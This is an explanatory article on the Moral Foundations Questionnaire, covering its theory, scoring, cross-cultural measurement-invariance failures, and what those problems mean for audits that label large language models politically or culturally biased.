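# Moral questionnaires that fit poorly across cultures, and their use in auditing AI models for bias

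## Moral questionnaires and their use in auditing AI models

Moral questionnaires are surveys that psychologists use to measure how much weight a person gives to different moral concerns, such as preventing harm or respecting authority. Since at least 2022, researchers have also used them to audit large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by testing which values a model expresses or favours. These audits often use the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, called MFQ-1 to distinguish it from a revised version that appeared in 2023. It yields scores for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Auditors compare a model's five scores with those of human groups, and often conclude that the model's morals are Western, liberal or conservative.

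In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues (2023) ran an early audit of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM, both long since superseded. They gave the model each item separately, 50 times, with instructions to rate it from 0 to 5, and took the most frequent rating as the model's answer. They then averaged the answers for each of the five moral foundations, and these five averages formed the model's moral profile.

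They then measured how far each profile lay from the average profiles of nine human groups: the liberals, moderates and conservatives among 1,613 anonymous internet volunteers, 7,226 American college students and 478 South Korean college students. To get the distance, take the gap between model and group on each foundation, ignore its sign, and add up the five gaps. Identical profiles have a distance of 0, and the largest possible distance is 25. These are the results for PaLM and two versions of GPT-3:

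| Human group | GPT-3 DaVinci2 | GPT-3 DaVinci3 | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online volunteers, liberal | 4.03 | 4.03 | 3.88 |
| Online volunteers, moderate | 1.48 | 3.42 | 2.75 |
| Online volunteers, conservative | 1.23 | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| American students, liberal | 4.83 | 3.87 | 4.38 |
| American students, moderate | 2.98 | 2.62 | 1.53 |
| American students, conservative | 2.57 | 2.90 | 2.10 |
| Korean students, liberal | 3.53 | 1.83 | 2.08 |
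| Korean students, moderate | 2.88 | 1.82 | 0.93 |
| Korean students, conservative | 2.57 | 2.07 | 0.90 |

Abdulhai and colleagues concluded that the models mostly resemble political conservatives, and suggested a slight conservative bias in the training data. DaVinci2's scores do resemble those of conservatives in all three samples. PaLM's scores are closest to those of the Korean conservatives, but the Korean moderates are only 0.03 further away, spread over five foundations, and among the American students PaLM is clearly closest to the moderates. DaVinci3 looks conservative when compared with the online volunteers and moderate when compared with either group of students. So the political label depends a good deal on the reference population, meaning the human group whose scores the auditor compares with the model's.

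The basic design has changed little since. Researchers still compare a model's profile with a human average and interpret the gap. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, gave a Norwegian translation of the questionnaire to six models that anyone can download, and compared their scores with those of 1,282 Norwegians. On a scale from 6 to 36, a small version of Google's Gemma 4 scored 33.0 on care and 33.3 on fairness, while the Norwegians averaged 26.7 and 27.0. On loyalty, authority and purity, its scores were close to the human averages. Their measure of distance is more refined than a sum of gaps because it accounts for how much Norwegians vary on each foundation and which scores tend to rise together.

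### Moral foundations theory

The five scores come from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph put forward in 2004. According to *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023), Haidt and Joseph reviewed evolutionary psychology, cultural psychology and anthropology to explain why moralities have so much in common yet differ so sharply. They proposed that people everywhere have access to a small set of moral intuitions, called foundations, and that each culture builds its own morality on them.

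Care is concern about suffering and cruelty. Fairness is concern about cheating, unequal treatment and the denial of rights. Loyalty is attachment to one's family, group or country, and authority is respect for rank, tradition and social order. Purity is aversion to things seen as disgusting, degrading or unnatural, and in many religions it extends to food, sex and the treatment of the dead. The theory's founders left the list of five open to additions and later set out criteria for them. People in many cultures must commonly judge one another by the concern and react with quick emotion when someone violates it. There must also be signs that people are innately prepared for it, and a plausible account of how it evolved.

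Psychologists call care and fairness the individualizing foundations, because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, which hold groups together. The division is visible in the Norwegian data that Andersen and Dichas used. People's care and fairness scores correlate at .61, and the three binding scores correlate with each other at between .64 and .67, while correlations across the divide run from .08 to .37. (A correlation of 1 would mean that two scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 that they are unrelated.)

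The theory was meant to account for cultural variety, but the questionnaire grew out of American politics. Haidt has described using the theory to explain to Democrats that most voters preferred George W. Bush to John Kerry in 2004 because Democrats argued from care and fairness, whereas Bush appealed to all five foundations. He, Jesse Graham and Brian Nosek began work on the questionnaire the following year. *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) reported the same contrast in four studies. Liberals endorsed care and fairness well above the other three foundations, while conservatives endorsed all five more equally. Nearly every claim that an AI model's morals lean left or right derives from this contrast.

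In 2011 Graham and colleagues published the paper that validated the questionnaire, largely with visitors to their own website, YourMorals.org. Atari and colleagues point out that even the Asian participants had visited a Western academic site and answered in English. Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan introduced the term WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) in 2010 for the societies that dominate psychologists' samples. They warned that findings from these societies may not hold for people in general. AI auditors now use the term to describe models.

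### What respondents see, and how the scoring works

The standard version of Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008) has 30 scored items, six for each foundation. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant different considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One consideration for care is "whether or not someone suffered emotionally". In the second half, they rate their agreement with statements, again from 0 to 5, such as the authority item "Respect for authority is something all children need to learn." On his website The Righteous Mind, Haidt calls a 20-item form the shortest that he and his colleagues are willing to endorse.

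Answers depend partly on which of the two formats a question uses, because judging a consideration relevant is different from agreeing with a moral claim, and people differ in how readily they do either. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) analysed answers from 464,229 people across five samples. Its statistical model accounted for the answers much better when it included the difference in format as well as the five foundations.

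Two further items are used to catch people who are not paying attention, and do not count towards any score. One is whether someone "was good at math", which an attentive reader should rate as irrelevant to right and wrong. The other is that it is better to do good than to do bad, which they should accept.

Each foundation's score is the sum of its six answers and ranges from 0 to 30. Dividing by six converts it to the 0 to 5 scale of the table above. Scores on the Norwegian version range from 6 to 36 because its answers start at 1. The form lists the average scores of politically moderate Americans as 20.2 on care, 20.5 on fairness, 16.0 on loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on purity.

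All 30 items are forward-keyed, meaning that a higher rating always raises the score. A respondent who ignores the content and answers 3 every time therefore scores 18 on all five foundations. That profile is about 2.3 from the average moderate American on the distance measure Abdulhai and colleagues used, which is closer than either version of GPT-3 in the table came to the moderate American students. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it shows that a short distance is weak evidence of a shared moral outlook. A flat profile also resembles the one Graham, Haidt and Nosek found among conservatives, who endorse the five foundations more equally than liberals do, so an auditor could mistake indifference to the questions for a conservative outlook.

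### Factor models and measurement invariance

Adding up six answers makes sense only if the six items reflect the same thing. Nobody can observe a person's regard for authority directly. What researchers can observe is that people who rate one authority item highly tend to rate the others highly too. A factor model explains such a pattern by assuming that an unobserved quantity, the construct (or factor), pushes all of those answers up or down together. For a single item the model is

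x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is the person's response and η (eta) is that person's level on the construct. The loading λ (lambda) is how much the response rises when the construct rises by one unit. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected response of someone whose construct level is zero. Analysts usually set zero at the average of one of the groups. The error ε (epsilon) covers everything else that affects the response, such as a misread word or a private association with the item.

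In an invented example, the item about children and respect has an intercept (τ) of 3.0 and a loading (λ) of 0.8 in one country. A person there with average regard for authority will tend to answer 3.0, and a person one unit above average 3.8. A second country has the same average regard for authority and the same loading, but an intercept of 3.5, perhaps because the translated word for "respect" suggests ordinary politeness. Its people will average half a point more on the item. If all six authority items behave like this, the second country scores three points higher out of 30, even though its people care no more about authority than people in the first.

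Errors average out to zero, so a group's mean response is τ + λα, where α (alpha) is the group's mean on the construct. When two groups share the same τ and λ, the difference between their mean responses is λ(αA − αB), which depends only on the construct. Otherwise, the difference also includes τA − τB and the effect of unequal loadings, and raw scores alone cannot separate these parts. An instrument has measurement invariance when it relates to its construct in the same way in every group tested. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) describes increasingly strict levels of invariance and what researchers may compare at each level.

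Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same factors in every group. The other levels of invariance require it, but it is not enough on its own to compare scores across groups, because the loadings and intercepts may still differ.

Under metric invariance, the loadings are also equal, so a one-unit change in the construct changes the answers by the same amount in every country. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether regard for authority rises as steeply with age in Norway as in South Korea. They still cannot compare averages, because means can be misleading even when loadings are equal, as they were for the two countries in the invented example.

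Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts, and researchers need it to compare group averages on the construct with confidence. This level matters most for audits, because a statement such as "Norwegians value purity less than Americans" compares averages. Many researchers accept partial invariance, in which at least two items per factor have equal loadings and intercepts, although Leitgöb and colleagues report that simulation studies disagree on whether this is enough. Groups can still differ when invariance holds, but a difference between their scores, or the lack of one, can be taken at face value.

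To test this, researchers first fit the factor model to each group's answers. They then force the loadings, and next the intercepts, to be equal across groups, checking at each step how much the fit worsens. Researchers use three fit indices throughout this literature, usually with cutoffs that the statisticians Li-tze Hu and Peter Bentler recommended in 1999.

- The comparative fit index (CFI) measures the improvement over a baseline model in which no item is related to any other. It runs from 0 to 1, higher is better, and the usual cutoff is .95.
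- The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's simplicity and the size of the sample. Lower is better, and it should stay below .06.
- The standardized root mean square residual (SRMR) is roughly the typical gap between the correlations in the data and those the model implies. Lower is better here too, with a cutoff of .08.

CFI and RMSEA can give conflicting results for the same model. Both are calculated from the chi-square statistic, which measures the total mismatch between model and data, minus the degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom are the number of observed variances and covariances minus the number of quantities the analyst estimates, which comes to 395 for 30 items and five correlated factors. Suppose that with 501 respondents the misfit after this subtraction is 120, compared with 1,000 for the baseline model. CFI is then 1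 − 120/1,000, or .88, which fails, while RMSEA is the square root of 120/(395 × 500), or about .025, which passes easily. This happens when the items are only weakly related, because even the baseline model then fits not too badly. It is a reason to distrust any study that reports a single favourable index. When researchers test one level of invariance after another, a common rule is that CFI should not fall by more than about .01 from one level to the next.

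### What "bias" can mean

When an audit ends in a finding of bias, the word may stand for any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

The most common claim is that a model's answers are closer to one group's than to another's. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), which uses ratings of short descriptions of wrongdoing, reports that models judge violations of care and fairness more severely than an American sample did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity less severely. It interprets this as a liberal slant. Other audits look for a cultural lean. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* (2024) compares the average scores of four models across eight languages. *LLM Ethics Benchmark* (2025) takes higher scores on care and fairness than on the binding foundations as a sign of WEIRD-like moral intuitions. This last inference is weak, because the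 benchmark's human baseline has the same ordering, from 95.2 on care down to 86.1 on purity. Calling the ordering WEIRD would require knowing that people outside WEIRD societies lack it, and that their scores mean the same thing.

A gap between a model and a human group also does not always amount to a political lean. *Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) found that the default answers of four models, taken together, matched neither American liberals nor American conservatives. The models agreed more strongly than both groups on all five moral foundations. Because the items were all forward-keyed, meaning that agreement always raises the score, a general tendency to agree would produce this pattern. The researchers say they cannot tell whether that tendency or their own prompt is the cause.

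To test the different claim that a model misdescribes a group, an auditor asks the model to answer as a conservative would, or to estimate what people in some country believe, and compares the result with answers from real members of the group. When Abdulhai and colleagues told DaVinci2 that it was politically conservative, its profile moved further from that of real conservatives, mainly because it gave fairness too little weight. They suspected that the model had picked up a caricature from its training data. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues saw something similar when models answered as invented conservative characters, such as a small-town shopkeeper in Iowa. The models' authority and purity ratings were about 1.4 points higher than those of real conservatives on a six-point scale. PsyPost's *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* describes the same kind of check applied to whole nations, comparing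 models' moral judgments with survey answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries.

A model can have a political lean and still describe other people's views accurately, just as a pollster with strong left-wing views may predict conservative answers well. A model with no detectable lean may still predict those answers badly. Misdescription is also easier to check than lean, because auditors can compare the model's predictions with people's survey answers, to the extent that the survey can be trusted.

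No questionnaire can establish by itself that a model's lean is a fault. That judgment also requires a standard for where the model ought to stand, such as the average of its users or of humanity, or the values its developer has announced. Abdulhai and colleagues make this judgment in their ethics statement, where they argue that a consistent political lean could promote unfair bias against opposing views, contrary to the ethics code of the Association for Computational Linguistics. That is a reasonable worry about a widely used system, but it assumes that a lean on the questionnaire carries over into the model's other behavior.

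They tested that assumption with a simulated charity appeal. DaVinci2 gave about $93 on average with no special prompt, and about $24 when told that it was conservative. Higher loyalty and authority scores go with conservatism in people, yet the prompts chosen to raise those scores in DaVinci2 increased its donations to about $145 and $98 respectively. They call these results somewhat contradictory. A prompt can evidently shift both the scores and the donations, but the experiment does not show whether the scores of a model without such a prompt predict its behaviour.

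How far any of these claims can be trusted depends on whether the questionnaire works across human groups, so that human averages mean the same thing in Seoul, Oslo and Iowa, and whether it works on models at all. Atari and colleagues, who include several of MFQ-1's creators, acknowledge that it failed a test of invariance across 27 countries. Three of the six models that Andersen and Dichas tested failed the attention check, and the average scores of those three were still close to the Norwegian ones.

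## Tests of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire across countries

When Graham and colleagues validated MFQ-1 in 2011, 94.7% of their participants came from Western industrialized democracies. The other 5.3% came from Eastern Europe, Latin America, Asia, the Middle East and Africa. Most participants had come to the researchers' website on their own because they were curious about their morals. In the paper's main study, 80% were American and 87% were White, and the average level of education was between a college degree and graduate school.

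The five-factor model fitted poorly even among Americans. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, report a CFI of .824 for the 26,014 Americans in the sample, well short of the usual cutoff of .95, although the RMSEA of .048 passes. Graham and colleagues preferred the model because it fitted better than those with fewer or more factors, but it still did not describe the answers well. CFI was slightly higher among 411 Latin Americans (.841) and 299 South Asians (.838), but these were English-speaking visitors to the same website and may not have resembled most people in their regions.

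### Twenty-seven countries, tested separately

Kathryn Iurino and Gerard Saucier, psychologists at the University of Oregon, ran the 27-country test that Atari and colleagues concede MFQ-1 failed. Their data came from the Survey of World Views, a 2012 online survey of students in 33 countries. Its designers chose the countries to represent the world's population, and the 33 hold about two thirds of it. Iurino and Saucier dropped countries with fewer than 100 respondents and kept 8,055 people, with samples ranging from 139 in Mexico to 411 in Morocco. All had answered the 20-item form in an official language of their country.

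Iurino and Saucier split the countries at random into three sets of nine, each spread across the world's regions. They planned in advance to test the five-factor model in the first set, revise it if it failed, and test the revision in countries whose data had not been used to revise it. The last step checks whether the revised model fits more than the quirks of the data used to build it.

The original model failed in all of the first nine countries: the United States, Argentina, Taiwan, Malaysia, India, Germany, Greece, Kenya and Turkey. In each country, the estimated correlation between at least two foundations was greater than 1, which is impossible.

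An estimated correlation can exceed 1 because a factor model corrects for measurement error in the items when it estimates how closely two constructs are related. In the simplest case, where all loadings are equal, the estimate is the typical correlation between items from different foundations divided by the typical correlation between items from the same foundation. Suppose that two care items correlate at .20, as do two fairness items, but that a care item and a fairness item correlate at .22. The estimated correlation between care and fairness is then .22/.20, or 1.1. Care items correlate more strongly with fairness items than with one another, so these answers don't support treating care and fairness as separate constructs. In a small sample, chance can push an estimate past 1, but this is unlikely to happen in all nine countries unless some of the true correlations are very high. Iurino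 and Saucier concluded that five factors were too many for the data.

They then looked for a five-factor arrangement that would work better. They pooled the nine countries, after removing differences between the countries' averages, and rotated the factors as close as possible to the pattern Graham and colleagues had published. Only 10 of the 20 items loaded most strongly on their intended foundation. Six of the loyalty, authority and purity items, all statements to agree or disagree with, formed one factor. Another factor consisted mainly of loyalty, authority and purity items from the other half of the questionnaire, where people rate how relevant a consideration is. Items for these three foundations therefore grouped by question format at least as much as by subject.

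The revised model produced usable estimates in six of the next nine countries (China, Morocco, Peru, Spain, Thailand and Ukraine), but not in Canada, Nepal or Tanzania. CFI was highest in Morocco, at .951, and lowest in Spain, at .788, so the model did not consistently fit better in Western countries. Iurino and Saucier then tested invariance across the six countries with usable estimates, which had 1,906 respondents in total.

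| Level of invariance | CFI | RMSEA | SRMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural (same factors) | .870 | .065 | .065 |
| Metric (same loadings) | .819 | .072 | .131 |
| Scalar (same intercepts) | .621 | .100 | .161 |

Forcing the loadings to be equal lowered CFI by .051, and forcing the intercepts to be equal lowered it by a further .198, against the usual allowance of about .01 per step. CFI was already too low at the configural level, which does not require equal loadings or intercepts, so the poor fit at that level is not explained by some researchers' objection that exact equality is too strict a requirement. In the last nine countries, the revised model ran only in Brazil and Singapore. It again produced impossible correlations in England, Japan, Poland and Bangladesh.

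Iurino and Saucier identified several possible problems with their own study. Their samples had a few hundred people per country, whereas Graham and colleagues had thousands of participants. The short form has only two items per foundation in each format, too few to model the formats separately. Everyone saw the items in the same order, which may have inflated the correlations between neighbouring items and so between foundations. Participants received money instead of feedback about their morals, which may have made them less motivated.

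Iurino and Saucier could check some possible explanations for MFQ-1's failure because the same students had filled in other questionnaires. The Social Axioms Survey, which measures general beliefs about how the world works, produced impossible estimates in only two countries. A personality inventory called the Questionnaire Big Six also came closer to invariance than MFQ-1 did. The choice of students and the sample sizes therefore probably don't explain most of the failure, although the shortness of the MFQ-1 form could still have contributed. Iurino and Saucier suspect that the Social Axioms Survey did better because an international team developed it from the start, whereas MFQ-1 was developed in the West and only later used elsewhere.

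### Thirty societies in two blocs

Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They used answers from 30 societies, collected by Many Labs 2, a project in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known psychology experiments, and sorted the societies into a WEIRD and a non-WEIRD bloc. Zakharin and Bates report that the five-factor model had a CFI of .94 in both blocs, with 4,971 people in the WEIRD bloc and 1,997 in the non-WEIRD one. This is just under the cutoff, and far better than anything Graham and colleagues had found.

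One reason for the better fit is that Many Labs 2 used only the 15 relevance items. These share one format, so differences in format could not affect the pattern of answers. The samples were also much larger, so impossible estimates were less likely to arise by chance.

A factor model can also fit a bloc of countries well when it would fit several of them poorly on their own, because it describes an average of the bloc. If an item reflects purity strongly in one non-WEIRD country and hardly at all in another, the item's loading for the bloc falls somewhere in between, and comparing two blocs cannot reveal the difference.

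Pooling data from several countries can create a factor that exists in none of them. Suppose that in each of two countries, people's answers to two purity items are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. People in one country average 4 on both items, and people in the other average 2. If a researcher pools equal numbers of people from each country, the two items correlate at .50, entirely because the countries' averages differ. Iurino and Saucier removed the countries' averages before pooling to prevent this.

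The two studies differ in items, sample sizes and grouping, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed to the difference in fit. Results from China suggest that the choice of items mattered a good deal. In the list that Zakharin and Bates compiled, the relevance items alone gave a CFI of .93 among 761 Chinese respondents, without any pooling of countries. All 30 items gave only .744 among 234 Chinese students, even in the best-fitting model.

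Even in this favourable study, only the grouping of items into five factors was "stable". Doğruyol and colleagues found that the loadings differed between the two blocs. They explained, as quoted in the lecture slides *Operationalising Moral Foundations Theory*, that the same statements measure the same foundations in both blocs, but "the strength of the link" differs.

Unequal loadings prevent researchers from ranking the two blocs on purity or comparing how strongly purity scores relate to other variables. If an item has a loading of 0.8 in one bloc and 0.4 in the other, a one-point gap between two people's answers stands for 1.25 units of the construct in the first bloc and 2.5 in the second. A researcher who finds that purity scores rise more steeply with religious belief in one bloc therefore cannot tell whether the link is stronger there or the items are more sensitive. The claim that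 people in both blocs tend to answer the relevance items in five clusters still holds, and it is useful support for the theory.

### Studies of single countries

Single-country studies can use larger samples and the full 30 items, which addresses two of Iurino and Saucier's concerns about their own data, but the fit is still poor. These figures, again from Zakharin and Bates, are for the five-factor model with all 30 items.

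| Sample | People | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey, three samples | 1,432 | .850 | .104 |
| New Zealand, national sample | 3,994 | .829 | .063 |
| Finland, national sample | 874 | .749 | .078 |
| South Korea, students | 478 | .681 | .068 |
| Hungary, students | 403 | .681 | .091 |
| Sweden, students | 540 | .679 | .072 |

The questionnaire fits no better in Sweden than in South Korea. Abdulhai and colleagues used the averages of the 478 South Korean students as a benchmark for GPT-3 and PaLM. Their finding that PaLM resembled Korean conservatives therefore relies on five scores that did not describe those students' own answers well.

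The strongest support for MFQ-1 in a Muslim-majority country comes from Turkey. *Validation of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in Turkey* (Yilmaz, Harma and colleagues, 2016) found that five factors described the answers better than two or three did. As with the original American data, a five-factor model can fit better than the alternatives and still fit poorly. The Turkish scales also varied in reliability. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of reliability in psychology, approaches 1 when the items on a scale rise and fall together, and .70 is the customary minimum. Alpha was .78 for authority and .76 for purity, but only .60 for care and .57 for fairness.

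*Foundations of morality in Iran* (Atari, Graham and Dehghani, 2020) tested a new Persian translation of the questionnaire. An exploratory analysis produced five factors, but they did not match the theory's five foundations and had no clear interpretation. Neither this structure nor the original one fitted adequately. Iranians and Americans also differed in how they responded to the items, so their raw scores were not comparable. The researchers then built a new model from Iranians' own moral values. Graham led the work on the original questionnaire, so hostility towards it is unlikely to explain these results. *Testing the Moral Foundations Questionnaire within a Muslim society* (Akhtar, Francis and colleagues, 2023) reports that other researchers using a Persian version found two factors in two datasets and three in another.

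Akhtar and colleagues surveyed 370 people aged 18 to 26 who had lived all their lives in Punjab, Pakistan. The scales' internal consistency (alpha) ranged from .70 for care to .55 for loyalty. Every loyalty item correlated with the rest of its scale below .35, the minimum the researchers had set. When they analysed all 30 items together, the answers divided by question format into two large groups, one of 12 relevance items and one of 14 agree-or-disagree statements. Each group included items from all five foundations, and only one statement, about compassion, belonged equally to both.

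Akhtar and colleagues turned each group of items into a 12-item scale, and alpha rose to .89 and .88. Longer scales have higher alphas, but doubling the length of the original scales would raise alpha only to about .78 on average. The two new scales correlated at just .29, although both are meant to cover the same moral concerns. People who felt closer to their religion agreed more with the statements (a correlation of .23), but closeness to religion was almost unrelated to the relevance ratings (.03). Akhtar and colleagues had expected this, reasoning that in a society that prizes respect for religion, for others and for oneself, people may hesitate to disown a virtue when taking a personal position on a statement, and feel freer when rating a general consideration. They recommend keeping the 12 relevance items as one scale and giving up the five separate scores. The study used a single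 sample of young people from one province, and its method sorts items into groups without testing how well the result fits.

Similar problems turn up in Western Europe. De Buck and Pauwels (2023), in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, gave the 20-item form in Dutch to 1,496 students in Ghent, Belgium. The five-factor model did not reach a solution because fairness and purity were too closely correlated. This is unexpected, since the theory classes fairness as an individualizing foundation and purity as a binding one. Alpha lay between .41 and .53 for all five scales. Low values are common. De Buck and Pauwels cite a review of 530 studies in which average alpha fell below .70 for four of the five foundations and tended to be lower for the short form than for the long one.

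They fell back on a three-factor model and found that its loadings differed between men and women. The difference was statistically significant, but the result is less solid than that suggests because CFI rose slightly when they forced the loadings to be equal, and the model fitted both sexes badly. In New Zealand and Sweden, by contrast, the 30-item form passed tests of equal loadings for men and women.

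The same Belgian students also completed the Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale. Respondents read about acts that violate one of the five foundations, such as kicking a dog hard in the head, and state how much money they would need to do each one, from nothing to a million euros, or that they would never do it for any amount. The five-factor model had a CFI of .94, and the loadings were equal for men and women, although the thresholds between answer options were not. The result is useful because only the instrument had changed, while the people, language and theory were the same. However, it does not clearly support five separate foundations. When De Buck and Pauwels grouped the foundations into three factors, these correlated at between .71 and .84, so the scale may mostly measure how unwilling people are to do something shocking for money.

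*Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire* (Harper and Rhodes, 2021) found that the original five-factor model fit poorly among British participants, so language cannot explain the result. Harper and Rhodes recruited 428 people through social media, most of them men, and added nine items about liberty, which the theory's founders had considered as a sixth foundation. The responses formed three factors: "traditionalism" (loyalty, authority and purity items), "compassion" (care and fairness items) and "liberty" (the added items). In a second sample of 322, the five-factor model had a CFI of .73. The three-factor model had a CFI of .77, which rose to .87 after Harper and Rhodes removed items that did not behave as expected. The study provides stronger evidence against the five-factor model than for the three-factor one, because .87 is still too low to indicate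 a good fit and the trimmed model was not tested on new people.

### A model that fits better

Zakharin and Bates investigated what a model of MFQ-1 needs in order to fit. They built a model on half of a sample of 2,039 British adults and confirmed it on the other half. They then applied it unchanged to four existing datasets, including one of Chinese students. The table shows how CFI improved in the largest of these datasets and in the Chinese one as they added parts to the model.

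| Model | Website visitors, mostly Western (7,130) | Chinese students (452) |
|---|---|---|
| Five foundations | .813 | .607 |
| Adding the two item formats | .877 | .794 |
| Adding binding and individualizing factors | .913 | .835 |
| Adding two more foundations | .931 | .871 |
| Adding a left–right "tilt" | .955 | .911 |
| Adding a general factor | .971 | .932 |

Care and fairness each kept their original six items, but the binding foundations split into narrower ones. Loyalty to one's country separated from loyalty to family and group, which Zakharin and Bates call loyalty to clan. Aversion to disgusting or unnatural acts separated from a religious concern with chastity and God's approval. Authority lost two items to these new foundations and narrowed to respect for hierarchy. The tilt factor raises a person's answers on equality and compassion while lowering them on authority and national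 pride, or the reverse.

The general factor raises a person's answers to every item. It could reflect a real difference in how much people care about morality, or it could be acquiescence, a habit of agreeing with questionnaire items whatever they say. Researchers normally separate the two with reverse-keyed items, which a person with strong moral concerns should disagree with. MFQ-1 has none, so researchers cannot tell from its scores alone whether a high scorer cares a lot about morality or just tends to agree.

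The final model fits better partly because it has 232 quantities to estimate, compared with 100 for five plain foundations, and a more flexible model always fits the data more closely. But it also worked in four further datasets, which is good evidence that it captures something real. In China, though, it passed only on RMSEA. Zakharin and Bates suggest cultural differences or phrases without exact Chinese counterparts as possible reasons, and note that the sample was young and 78% female.

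They also estimated the loadings separately in each sample, without constraining them to be equal. Good fit in several countries is therefore evidence that the same factors appear there, but not that scores are comparable. The model also does not support using the scores that most researchers report. Those scores are sums of six answers, and according to the model, each sum mixes the foundation with question format, political leaning and a general tendency to give high ratings.

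### Translation, item format and theory

Translation cannot be the main reason the questionnaire fits poorly across countries, because it also fits poorly in English. Six of the 27 countries in Iurino and Saucier's study took the survey in English: the United States, Canada, England, India, Kenya and Singapore. Of these, only Singapore produced usable estimates, and the fit there was poor (CFI = .793). Harper and Rhodes's British results support the same conclusion, as does the poor fit other researchers have found among Black Americans. Translation probably does more harm to intercepts, since a slightly warmer or stronger word can raise everyone's answer to an item. Researchers could separate this effect from a real difference in values by asking bilingual people to answer in both languages.

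The case against the item format is much stronger. Akhtar and colleagues found the split between formats in Pakistan, and Iurino and Saucier found it among the binding items in nine pooled countries. In Zakharin and Bates's Chinese data, modelling the split improved fit more than any other single change, raising CFI by .187. Accounting for format also greatly improved fit in the much larger samples of Wormley and colleagues. This is a fault of the questionnaire, and a new one could avoid it by using a single format. The split also helps explain why Doğruyol and colleagues, who had only relevance items, got much better results than Iurino and Saucier.

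Even after Zakharin and Bates allowed for the questionnaire's format, the model still fit poorly, with a CFI of .877 in the mostly Western sample and .794 in China. Part of the remaining misfit may come from the theory's list of foundations. Researchers who derived the factors from people's answers found three in Britain, seven in a model that began with British data, and five unfamiliar ones in Iran. If people everywhere built their morals on the same five foundations, and the items captured them, these results should agree more. However, the theory's founders never insisted on exactly five, and in Belgium the Sacredness Scale recovered the five much better from the same people. The failure of MFQ-1 is therefore weak evidence against moral foundations in general, but stronger evidence against treating its five scores as universal dimensions.

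The theory most clearly needed revision in its treatment of fairness. One item on the fairness scale is the statement that it is immoral for children of the rich to inherit large sums when children of the poor get nothing. In Pakistan this was the weakest fairness item, correlating at .25 with the rest of the scale. In Britain, agreement with it mainly indicated low traditionalism, and in Zakharin and Bates's model it loaded on the left-leaning side of the tilt factor. A person can care deeply about cheating and the denial of rights without thinking inheritance is unfair. Atari and colleagues accept the criticism that the theory had neglected equality, and they now treat equality and proportionality, the idea that rewards should match contributions, as separate foundations.

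## Whether moral foundation scores mark left and right in the same way everywhere

A questionnaire's scores can distinguish liberals from conservatives even if its factor model fits badly, because a score that mixes several things may still correlate with politics. Claims that an AI model is liberal or conservative rely on this correlation. They also assume that it is much the same wherever people use the AI model as it is in the United States, where psychologists first described it.

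### The American finding

The first of the four studies that Graham and colleagues published in 2009 surveyed 1,613 volunteers from Project Implicit, a research website, of whom 902 called themselves liberal, 366 moderate and 264 conservative. The volunteers rated how relevant 15 considerations, three for each foundation, were to their judgments of right and wrong. The more conservative people were, the lower they rated care and fairness and the higher they rated loyalty, authority and purity. The effects were moderate in size. After allowing for age, gender, education and income, a person one standard deviation more conservative than average scored about a quarter of a standard deviation from the average on a typical foundation.

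Abdulhai and colleagues later used these volunteers' averages as a benchmark for GPT-3 and PaLM. The conservative benchmark came from at most 264 people. The three authority items had an alpha of .39, below the customary minimum of .70.

The second study, of 2,212 volunteers who were US residents or citizens, added statements to agree or disagree with. The table shows the estimated effect of political identity in each format. Negative numbers mean liberals scored higher, and positive numbers mean conservatives did.

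| Foundation | Relevance ratings | Agreement with statements |
|---|---|---|
| Care | −.27 | −.32 |
| Fairness | −.36 | −.43 |
| Loyalty | .11 | .67 |
| Authority | .39 | .62 |
| Purity | .38 | .57 |

The effect on loyalty is six times as large for statements as for relevance ratings. One of the loyalty statements asked whether a government should look after its own people even when that leaves other nations worse off. That is close to a political question, so its link with conservatism partly reflects its political content. The factor model also corrects these estimates for measurement error. The loyalty statements had an alpha of only .24, so without the correction the .67 would shrink to roughly .33 (.67 multiplied by the square root of .24), which is the difference an auditor working with raw scores would see.

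In the third study, visitors to YourMorals.org stated how much money they would need to violate each foundation. Conservatives asked for more than liberals to violate loyalty, authority and purity. When the researchers controlled for religious attendance, age, gender and education, conservatives also asked for slightly more to violate care and fairness, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. So even among these mostly American volunteers, the evidence that conservatives care more about loyalty, authority and purity was stronger than the evidence that liberals care more about care and fairness.

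Graham and colleagues did not expect the pattern to match left and right in every society. They pointed out that socialist and communist movements have put the group's welfare above individual rights, and that libertarians, whom many people place on the right, prize individual liberty.

### Other countries

The 2009 paper included a small test of whether the finding holds across countries. Graham and colleagues divided the first sample into 695 Americans, 477 Britons and 417 people from elsewhere, and concluded that the item loadings and the effects of politics were equal across the three groups. An ordinary chi-square test would reject equal loadings (a difference of 42.27 on 20 degrees of freedom, p ≈ .003), but with almost 1,600 people this test detects even trivial differences. The bigger limitation is that the third group combined Argentines, Canadians and everyone else.

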